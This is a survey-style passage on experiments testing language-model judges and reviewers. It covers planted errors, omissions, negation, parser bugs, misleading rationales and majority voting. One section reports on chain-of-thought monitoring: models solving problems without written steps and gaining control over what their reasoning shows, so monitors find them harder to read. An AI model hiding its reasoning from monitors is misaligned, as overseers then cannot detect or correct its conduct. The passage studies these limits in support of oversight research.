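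In the main experiment, a model was asked to improve each altered answer twice, once with a simulated user comment and once without. The comment was short and casual, such as "Other way around, X causes Y." Gemini 3 Flash removed the fault in 86.3% of cases without the comment and 95.6% with it. The comment helped Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, more. The paper's text gives Qwen3-8B's rates as 42.7% without the comment and 77.9% with it, but the breakdown by type of error, shown here, averages 49.2% and 80.8%.

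| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash, no comment | Gemini 3 Flash, with comment | Qwen3-8B, no comment | Qwen3-8B, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality inversion | 86.6% | 97.2% | 52.6% | 78.9% |
| Crucial omission | 85.0% | 94.9% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| Entity swap | 85.1% | 94.8% | 47.4% | 83.1% |
| Logic operator reversal | 88.5% | 95.5% | 49.4% | 82.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash repaired most of the faults without being told there were any, so a capable model can find most planted reversals in short technical answers from the text and its own knowledge. Vaguer comments helped less. In a smaller test, the model repaired 92.8% of the faults when the comment named the problem without the solution and 89.7% when it only said that the answer was wrong. For causality inversions, it repaired fewer faults when told only that the answer was wrong than when given no comment (79.6% against 84.8%), though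 with about 100 answers in that test the difference could be chance.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions of each answer. Often both revisions had removed the fault, so the judge could reasonably prefer either. The comparison is informative only when the revision made with the comment removed the fault and the other did not. The researchers ran the same comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had commented on an answer.

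| Source of the fault | Model revising | Cases | Judge chose the repaired version | Judge chose the faulty version | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The same judge that recognised nearly every fault side by side chose the repaired version in only about half of the first group. One reason is that these 205 cases are hard, since Gemini 3 Flash had failed to repair them alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that a model judges badly where it also repairs badly, and they tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. It chose the repaired version in 87.7% of cases where it had made its own repair without help, and in 72.2% of cases where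 it had needed the comment. That fits a shared blind spot, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a subtle fault is harder for any model both to repair and to judge. Testing two equally capable models with different weaknesses could separate the explanations, but the experiment included no such pair.

Style seems to be another reason. Revisions made without a comment contained more changes to tone and formatting, and fewer changes of substance, than those made with one. The researchers took answers that Gemini 3 Flash had polished without removing the fault and had it revise them again, with and without the comment. In 123 cases, only the revision made with the comment fixed the fault. The judge chose that version in just 34.2% of these cases, even though both versions had been polished twice.

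All these percentages depend on labels from a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also decided which revisions had removed the fault, although for that task it had the comment explaining what was wrong. Its labels agreed well with human annotators on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). With agreement that low, many of the pairs from real conversations may not contain one good and one bad answer, so the 34% and 54% measured on them are weak evidence about the judge.

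Even good labels can distort the results for planted faults, because the 205 cases are a small subset of the 2,000 pairs. Suppose the labelling model wrongly failed 5% of sound revisions, which is consistent with a kappa of 0.81. Gemini 3 Flash made roughly 1,800 sound revisions without a comment, so about 90 of them would be mislabelled, and most of those would end up among the 205. Both versions in those pairs would be sound. If the judge chose the commented revision in 27% of them, as it did across all 2,000 pairs, its accuracy on the genuine cases would be about 75% instead of 55%, which is still far below 97%. Nobody checked the judge's preferences by hand, because the researchers found the long, varied answers too difficult for people to compare.

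### Errors planted in scientific papers

A scientific paper usually states its main findings several times, so a judge can catch a reversed sentence by comparing it with the rest of the paper. Alharbi (2026) relied on this in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each edit left contradicting evidence elsewhere in the paper. Some changed a number in the abstract, some made a figure's description disagree with the figure, and some reversed a stated trend, such as by saying that accuracy "degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show it improving.

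Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote reviews of the papers. When simply asked for a review, they mentioned 12.1% of the errors and none of the reversed trends. When told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures, they mentioned 22.2% of the errors. Their scores averaged at least 7 out of 10, even for papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

A reviewer's failure to mention an error doesn't necessarily mean it approved the error, because reviews are selective and the reviewer wasn't asked about that sentence. This explanation mostly doesn't apply when the models were told to cross-check, and they still missed 78% of the errors. A bigger limitation is that the models are old and were well behind the frontier by 2026.

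Newer models do better, though unevenly. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from a flipped sign on a minor mathematical term to a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Each reviewing model received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

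| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Given an equally plain request, GPT-5.5 found five times the proportion of errors that Alharbi's models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Alharbi's models until it received the long instructions. The comparison is rough because the two studies planted different errors in different papers, but it suggests that a low detection rate can reflect how a model interprets a request as much as its ability to detect errors.

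Citation errors were the hardest to find in nearly every condition. A reversed citation may be impossible to detect from the paper under review alone, because that paper need not state what the cited paper concluded. With the long instructions, the three models found 11% to 21% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers and 27% to 58% in the machine-learning papers, whose literature they probably know better. A system that had to fetch and read each cited paper found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics.

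Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every reviewer on clean copies. They call a mistaken complaint about correct text a false positive, but in the terms used here it is a false negative. Mistaken complaints made up less than 9% of the three models' complaints in astrophysics, but 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning with the long instructions. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. These percentages are shares of complaints, not of papers, so they can't be combined with the detection rates to calculate balanced accuracy.

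Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71. Litvak compares this with *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), where the best configuration found 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. Neither figure measures how often the AI reviewers' comments were wrong. In the psychology test, GPT-5.5 without the extra reasoning made 704 comments on the ten papers, and nobody counted how many were justified.

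The lowest detection rates come from *ProReviewer* (2026), which used 115 papers with one altered finding, result or conclusion in each. Its best reviewer, a small model trained to investigate a paper step by step, reported 27% of the errors. Most failures were overlooked numerical inconsistencies or incorrect reasoning about the direction of causation. In some cases the model noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

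Averages like these can hide how much worse models do on subtle errors than on obvious ones. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models checked legal documents for planted citations that did not support the text. They caught nearly all the easy ones, but between 36.5% and 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions and between 51.5% and 82.7% in lawyers' briefs. Models that caught more planted citations also tended to reject more valid ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious, rejecting 4.1% of the valid citations in court opinions.

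### Missing steps and missing facts

Omissions can escape notice because they leave no text to object to. The models caught nearly all of the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors in the harder test, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, one paper had lost its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system asked about unreported measures. In the formula for a panel of critics, the shared blind spot would then be at most 7% of the set. Some of the seven might only be hard to catch, but the same models found no more errors when run three times.

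The newest models can detect some omissions very well. In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) tested 12 models on calculations that hospital physicists use, for example to set the dose of a radiotherapy beam. Each model checked a colleague's calculations, half of which were correct and half of which contained one planted error. The models were given every number they needed and had to supply only standard professional knowledge. Five of them caught at least 96.7% of the errors and rejected at most 4% of the correct calculations. Most of the errors were large, and Nusrat estimates that a checker doing no calculation could catch 37% of them while rejecting 5% of correct work.

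Even a checker performing at those limits could raise many false alarms in a hospital where errors are rare. If one calculation in 100 were wrong, it would reject about four correct calculations for every error it caught.

Nusrat also ran a small exploratory test of one omission, a correction for the distance between the radiation source and the patient. In one example, leaving it out changed the result by 3%, more than the 1% the grading allowed. The three best models noticed the missing correction in all 20 faulty worksheets, while three weaker ones accepted 16 to 18 of the 20. One of the weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, had applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations. Claude Opus 5.5 had applied it in all 20 of its own but accepted six of 20 wrong results when it saw only the colleague's final figure. A judge can therefore use a rule when producing an answer and still fail to apply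 it when checking someone else's.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) compared omitted steps with invented facts. Four judges read worked solutions to school mathematics problems and decided whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required step, and some contained a plausible supporting fact that was not in the problem. The table gives the share of each type that the judges marked invalid.

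| Judge | Intact solution | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. This may be reasonable, because a reader can sometimes supply the missing step. For example, a solution might state that a stall sold 14 cakes at $3 each and gave half the money to charity, then conclude that it gave $21. The solution skips the multiplication, but the answer follows. Madiraju accepts this point and treats the pass rates as a measure of insensitivity to gaps, not as proof that the judges accept invalid reasoning. The rate for Qwen2.5-3B is even less informative, because that judge answered "valid" for 148 of 150 items.

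The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, was more discriminating. It accepted 98.0% of intact solutions and 70.7% of those with an invented fact, a Youden's J of 0.27. For deleted steps, its J was only 0.03. Madiraju had predicted that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards missing steps, the opposite of this result. The suggested explanation is that an invented fact is visible in the text, while noticing a missing step requires reconstructing the whole derivation. Madiraju names two useful controls that the experiment lacked, solutions with plain arithmetic errors and an instruction to check that every step was present.

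The pattern reversed when a model had to continue the reasoning instead of judging it. Madiraju deleted or corrupted one intermediate value in a chain of reasoning and had Gemma-4-E2B finish the problem. The model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time when the value was missing late in the chain, but 34.5% of the time when the value was present but wrong. It usually worked out the missing value, but tended to continue with the wrong one.

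### Reversals inside the checking apparatus

A checking system can also report the opposite verdict even when the judge has read the text correctly. The error may come from the question the judge was asked or from the program that records its answer.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges pairs of opposite questions about the same material, such as whether an answer was truthful and whether it was not truthful. Other pairs covered toxic language, grammar, and whether a response gave real help towards a prohibited goal. A consistent judge says yes to one question in each pair and no to the other. GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, contradicting itself on 5.7% of pairs on average. Random answers would be contradictory on half the pairs, but Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 66% and Qwen 2.5 3B on 60%, so these small judges often gave the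 same reply whether or not the question contained a negation.

If the two questions are true opposites, exactly one verdict in each contradiction is wrong. A judge's error rate, averaged over both wordings, is therefore at least half its contradiction rate, which gives a minimum of 2.8% for GPT-5-mini. The true rate could be much higher, since a judge can give consistent answers that are wrong. Consistency on one task also did not guarantee consistency on another. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar pairs and 71% of the toxicity pairs.

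More recent models still have trouble with negation, at least when they have to produce an answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" after the models had answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time. People seldom ask such questions, and a yes-or-no verdict is a different task, so these rates don't transfer to judges. But they are a reason to avoid negations in a judge's instructions where a plain question would do.

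Negation can also mislead researchers who test judges. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe in *JudgeSense* how it spoiled an earlier version of their benchmark, which tested whether judges give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was accurate. A judge that understood both questions would give opposite answers, which the benchmark recorded as inconsistency. The apparent rate of inconsistency was almost the same for every judge, whereas a real weakness would be expected to vary between models, so the researchers concluded that the benchmark was at fault and withdrew the figures.

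The rebuilt benchmark asks every question in the same direction. Across 25 judges, changing the wording still reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy and by 18.1 points for coherence ratings on a five-point scale. Both figures account for how often a judge's verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute more than half of the coherence effect to the five-point scale, because a verdict can shift more easily among five ratings than between yes and no.

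The simplest reversal came from the code that read a judge's verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied whether small models abandon correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each final answer and returned a word such as "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT". The program reading these verdicts searched for "CORRECT" first. Since "INCORRECT" contains that string, the program recorded every wrong answer as right, a false positive rate of 100%, however accurate the judge was.

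In the first run, the program counted 190 answers as correct, none as incorrect and ten as retracted. Aamir and Bin Adil knew this was impossible, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters doesn't answer every trivia question correctly and they had read transcripts in which it committed to a wrong answer. They changed the program to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to repeat the grading, which took minutes.

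They had used a judge because simple text matching made a related mistake. If a model abandons the correct answer and writes "it's not Mars, it's Venus", a program searching for "Mars" still finds it and marks the response correct. Text matching therefore underestimated how often the two models abandoned correct answers, by about 18 and 24 percentage points.

The parser's fault was easy to notice because it affected every wrong answer. If it had misread one "INCORRECT" in ten, the totals would have looked plausible. Planted errors can also help catch these less frequent faults. An experimenter can send a batch of known wrong answers through the whole system and check whether any come back marked as right.

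## Experiments on how written reasoning sways a judge

Many producers write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can choose whether a judge reads it. Reading the reasoning could help the judge find a mistake that isn't visible in the answer alone, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially if the producer wrote the reasoning to fit that answer.

### Why coherent reasoning may not explain an answer

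A language model computes each word from all the text before it, including the user's prompt. Suppose a doctor asks whether relapse rose on the drug and adds that a colleague thinks it did. The colleague's opinion might determine the answer before the model writes any reasoning. The model could still write several sensible steps about immune cells that end in "rose", because it was trained on many such explanations. Each step might follow from the one before, even though none of them affected the answer.

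Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2023, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?*. That year, Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced tests such as early answering, which makes a model answer before it has finished its reasoning. If the early answer matches the final one, the remaining steps probably did not determine it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints, even ones that had clearly influenced their answers.

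Written steps are more likely to be genuine when a model cannot solve the problem without them. By late 2026, models could solve much harder problems without writing anything out. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), says that without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The estimated limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

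AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Its two rough indicators are how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some architecture changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that more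 capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls both indicators imperfect. The first is imperfect because a model that can solve a problem without writing may still use the steps it writes.

Most experiments on judges test whether false or incomplete reasoning changes the verdict. They do not establish whether the reasoning produced the answer, which is harder to measure.

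### Long reasoning and wrong answers

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges assess answers with and without the answering model's reasoning. One set contained 500 factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ), of which Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 23.2% correctly. Acting as judge, the same model rated 57.8% of the answers as correct when it saw only the answers, and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning.

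Tu and colleagues report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers as shares of all answers. The table shows them as false positive rates (the share of wrong answers accepted) and false negative rates (the share of correct answers rejected).

| Judge | False positives, answer only | False positives, with reasoning | False negatives, answer only | False negatives, with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, answer only | Balanced accuracy, with reasoning |
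|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7% | 85.7% | 15.5% | 4.3% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19.3% | 57.0% | 25.0% | 14.7% | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1% | 23.4% | 8.6% | 25.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 74.2% |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong, based on their size and their ability to answer questions. The other seven judges, two of which are in the table, all accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning, while the strong judges accepted fewer. Seeing the reasoning led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correctly reject a wrong answer on 16.6% of the questions and to mistakenly accept one on 0.6%.

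Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. This holds for the wrong answers, which these judges rejected more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones. Claude's ordinary accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, while its balanced accuracy fell by almost seven points. Rejecting every answer would have been 76.8% accurate.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the distortion was in the opposite direction because Qwen3-8B had answered 94% of them correctly. When shown the reasoning, Qwen3-8B as judge accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. Its accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 94.6% because it almost stopped rejecting right answers.

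The strong judges did much worse when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, which answered 46.4% of the NQ questions correctly. Seeing its reasoning raised the false positive rate from 11.6% to 63.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 17.2% to 87.3% for GPT-4o. Both judges rejected most of the same wrong answers when they saw no reasoning, so ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the increase. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looked more plausible and better structured, but they did not measure either quality.

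They did test fluency separately, by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, including one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. The insertions did not change any answer, and 44.8% of the answers were right. The inserted sentences cut GPT-4o's pass rate from 48.6% to 18.4% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when placed at the end. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0%, so it rejected nearly all the right answers. The judges were instructed to assess the answer, and the inserted sentences were irrelevant to whether it was right, although a judge might reasonably suspect a malfunction when reasoning about a pop song begins with the Earth's orbit.

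Making the inserted sentences false usually lowered pass rates further, but the number of falsehoods had no consistent effect. GPT-4o passed 13.4% of answers when one of the four sentences was false and 23.4% when all four were.

The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first. They also had to reply "certain" or "uncertain", so some rejections may reflect doubt about an answer rather than a belief that it was wrong. Newer judges that work through the question before answering might be harder to mislead. The problem also extends beyond question answering. A January 2026 study found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised judges' false positives.

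### Changing only the rationale

Comparing answers with and without reasoning does not show which part of the reasoning changed the verdict. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) kept the question, the evidence and the proposed answer fixed and varied only the rationale, a short written justification. The judge was informed, meaning it had the passages needed to check the answer.

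Zhang and Wu used 400 questions that required combining several facts. For each one, DeepSeek supplied an answer and a rationale, and another call to DeepSeek judged whether the evidence supported the answer. Besides the original rationale, they tried a harmless paraphrase, a version with a wrong name, date or other detail, a version that implied a different answer, and no rationale. The table gives the share of outputs that the judge marked as supported when it was told to check the rationale.

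| Rationale shown | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97.0% | 93.0% |
| Original | 85.5% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Paraphrase | 84.5% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Wrong detail | 46.5% | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| Different answer implied | 45.0% | 65.0% | 48.0% |

Good rationales barely changed the outcome. The judge also gave its own final answer, and the original rationale changed the accuracy of those answers by at most one percentage point. False rationales changed the judge's verdict on 34% to 55% of the questions, and on 10% to 22% under a plainer prompt that did not mention checking the rationale. For comparison, repeating the judgement with identical material changed 1.5% of the verdicts.

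Whether such a change is a mistake depends on what the user receives. If the user sees only the answer, the judge makes a false negative when it rejects a correct answer because the rationale is false. If the user also reads the rationale, accepting that output is a false positive. An audit of 42 properly corrupted rationales found 13 false negatives and 16 false positives. Separately, a human annotator who did not know the judge's verdicts reviewed ten corrupted outputs that the judge had accepted, and rejected or was unsure about nine of them.

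Much of this confusion came from asking for a single verdict. On the 100 HotpotQA questions, Zhang and Wu had the judge give separate verdicts on whether the evidence supported the answer, whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence, and whether the whole output was acceptable. The judge accepted 12% of the outputs with a wrong detail, down from 66%, and 9% of those that implied a different answer, down from 65%. It still marked the answer as supported in 90% and 84% of these cases, respectively. It passed every output with an original or paraphrased rationale, so the improvement did not come from the judge being stricter in general.

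Rationales swayed some judges far more than others. On HotpotQA, false rationales changed 75% to 77% of a Qwen model's verdicts and 28% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. They changed only 2% to 8% of the verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before replying. Zhang and Wu suggest that it may have worked out the answer on its own from the evidence. A judge that nearly ignores the rationale is hard to mislead with a false one, but it also won't report that the rationale is false. It might approve a summary that correctly said whether the drug raised or lowered relapse but explained the effect with an invented mechanism, such as nerve repair.

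In this experiment, a rationale counts as faithful if it agrees with the evidence, even if it was written afterwards and doesn't reflect how the producer reached its answer. Zhang and Wu found that 11 of 100 unaltered rationales failed even this narrower standard.

### Omissions that people and models miss

Reasoning can also mislead by leaving something out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with explanations of moral judgements about images and short scenarios. They removed a premise or a step from some explanations, added a contradiction or an invented detail to others, and left the rest intact. Each of 800 people read one explanation and reported whether it contained an error. Six models did the same task.

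| Explanation | People who reported an error | Models, lowest to highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | not comparable |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

Omissions were the hardest errors for people and every model to detect. People reported omissions only 24 percentage points more often than they wrongly flagged intact explanations. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have filled in a missing premise because it seemed obvious. The same may be true of deleted steps in worked solutions.

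People who missed an error agreed with the model's conclusion about as much as people who had read an intact explanation. Confident wording also made errors easier to miss. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their stated trust hardly varied. These figures include the intact explanations, so they do not measure detection alone.

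The wording of a model's instructions mattered more. In a separate comparison, a generic prompt caught 31% of the omissions, and a prompt that listed the types of error caught 79%. Both flagged 20% of the intact explanations. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90% but flagged half of the intact explanations. Youden's J was therefore 0.11 for the generic prompt, 0.59 for the list and 0.40 for the targeted prompt. The paper is inconsistent about which prompt it used for the main test of six models, so the 30% to 68% range may understate what those models can do.

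Repeating the check still left most omissions undetected. When Park and colleagues ran it five times on 50 explanations of each type, the model caught every contradiction every time, but it caught only 42% of the omissions even once. Omissions were also the most common error GPT-5.2 found in the six models' own unaltered explanations, and it may have undercounted them, since models often miss omissions.

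### When the judge rationalises its own verdict

A judge can also reach a verdict first and then write reasons for it, whether it is assessing one answer or a debate. Tapwal and colleagues tested this with irrelevant labels. If a label changes the verdict or the reasons while the texts stay the same, the judge is not relying on the texts alone.

They built a data set of 1,000 summaries and used five small judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most trials a judge compared two paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The comparison appeared under five labelling conditions:

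- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** labels correctly stating whether each summary came from a language model or from an older extraction program.
- **Flip:** the same labels swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges with no useful information.
- **Reveal-after:** swapped labels first, then the correct ones after the judge had given a verdict.

In the trials with paraphrases, the "true" and "swapped" labels were both assignments by the researchers, because the same model had written both texts.

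The main measure of outcome anchoring, or how far labels pull the verdict, is a ratio. Let F be the increase in verdicts for the summary that the label favours, compared with the blind condition. Let O be the increase for the other summary and T the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. The score is

anchoring = F / (F + O + T).

A score of 1 means that every increase went to the favoured summary, but it doesn't show how large the increase was. If labels changed the verdicts from 40–40 with 20 ties to 41–39 with 20 ties, the score would be 1.00 even though the shares moved by only one point. Tapwal and colleagues therefore also report F by itself.

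When the judges gave a verdict before explaining it, all five scored 1.00 with true labels and about zero with swapped labels. This is hard to reconcile with the judges simply following the labels, because a judge that did so should have scored highly in both conditions. The presence of labels may have pushed the judges' choices in one direction, whatever the labels were.

Rationale anchoring, the labels' effect on the judge's stated reasons, is closer to rationalisation. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations in cases where the labels had left the verdict unchanged. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations moved towards language that matched the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For the other three judges, the share was about 10% or less. These figures come from an automatic measure of word meaning, and no human reader confirmed them.

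The paper also reports that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the stated formula, drift that high would mean that two explanations of the same verdict were nearly opposite in meaning. This seems unlikely, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the explanations changed.

#### Fixing the evidence before the score

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note, and cannot edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each summary from the notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict. The researchers compared this method with direct verdicts and with a prompt that told the judge to consider the same four criteria but did not make it commit to evidence first.

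| Result across the five judges | Direct verdict | Criteria only | Evidence fixed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between equivalent summaries, no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdict changed after labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Verdicts gained by a summary with added padding | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

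The largest improvement was a drop in revised verdicts. This may be partly because a judge forced to choose between equivalent summaries chooses arbitrarily and changes its choice easily, whereas a judge that declares a tie has less reason to change. But the judges given only criteria also declared many ties and still revised about four verdicts in five, so fixing the evidence seems to have had its own effect. None of the five conditions repeated the question with the labels unchanged, so some revisions may have occurred because the judge was asked again.

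Padding a summary with redundant text or rewriting it in a more confident tone swayed the judges more when they used criteria alone than when they gave direct verdicts. The four criteria seem to have given the judges more ways to praise the padding, for example as completeness. Telling judges to reason before deciding may thus increase rationalisation unless they have to base their reasons on quoted evidence.

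A judge can also quote evidence selectively. The evidence-first prompt still displayed the labels, so a judge may choose a winner as soon as it sees them and then pick quotations to match. Removing the labels would be simpler where they have no bearing on quality. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

They also give no confidence intervals and did not test whether the method helps judges find errors. It might help with the relapse summary if the judge had to quote the trial's two relapse rates before scoring accuracy. A judge without the trial report could only quote the summary's reversed claim.

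### Whether to show the reasoning

Hiding the reasoning prevents it from misleading the judge, but it also removes evidence. Whether to hide it depends partly on what the judge is supposed to detect. In Zhang and Wu's experiment, a judge with the source passages did almost as well without the rationale, so there is little reason to show one if only the answer matters. A judge that has to detect rationalised outputs needs to see the reasoning, because the fault may be in the reasoning itself.

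The same applies to monitoring AI agents for misconduct, where the reasoning may reveal an intention before any harmful action. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that in practical settings, monitors that read an agent's reasoning outperformed those that saw only its actions. It also reports that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called such monitoring promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and recommended more investment in it. The late-2026 findings from AISI and OpenAI support that warning.

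When a judge has no sources, Tu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of showing it the reasoning depends on how strong the producer is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw a weak producer's reasoning and far more when it saw a strong producer's. Developers who test a judge on a weak producer could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about showing it a stronger producer's reasoning. A possible compromise is to ask the judge for a verdict on the answer before showing it the reasoning, and then for a separate verdict on the reasoning. Zhang and Wu used separate questions, which supports the separate verdict, but they showed the judge everything at once, so the order remains untested.

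Another approach, described in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), is to add a training stage that rewards reasoning for how informative it is about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. It improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In models without this damage, it also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

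This reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, regardless of whether the output is true. A model that always wrote a neat biological story to match its reversed claim about relapse could also score well.

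## Resampling, self-checking and agreement among models

Some checks measure whether a model gives the same answer again, approves its own output or agrees with other models, rather than directly judging whether the answer is true. These checks are easy to run and mostly need no answer key, but they work only if errors vary more than correct answers do.

### Voting and semantic entropy

A self-consistency check samples several answers and keeps the most common one. Suppose a producer gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about four. The right answer nearly always gets the most votes, even though each sample is more likely to be wrong than right.

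Voting makes matters worse if the producer gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With 11 independent samples, the chance of at least six wrong votes is

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to 11, or about 0.75.

The majority is therefore wrong 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. With 41 samples it is wrong about 90% of the time. Voting is poorly suited to catching reversed outputs because a question about direction often has only two possible answers, so the wrong samples all agree. Sampling the relapse summary 40 times helps only if the producer reads that trial correctly more than half the time.

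Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so a program cannot simply count them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method for such answers, which Kuhn, Farquhar and their colleagues developed:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

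If all ten summaries of a trial state that relapse rose, the entropy is zero. If six state that it rose and four that it fell, the entropy is 0.97 bits, a sign that the producer is unsure.

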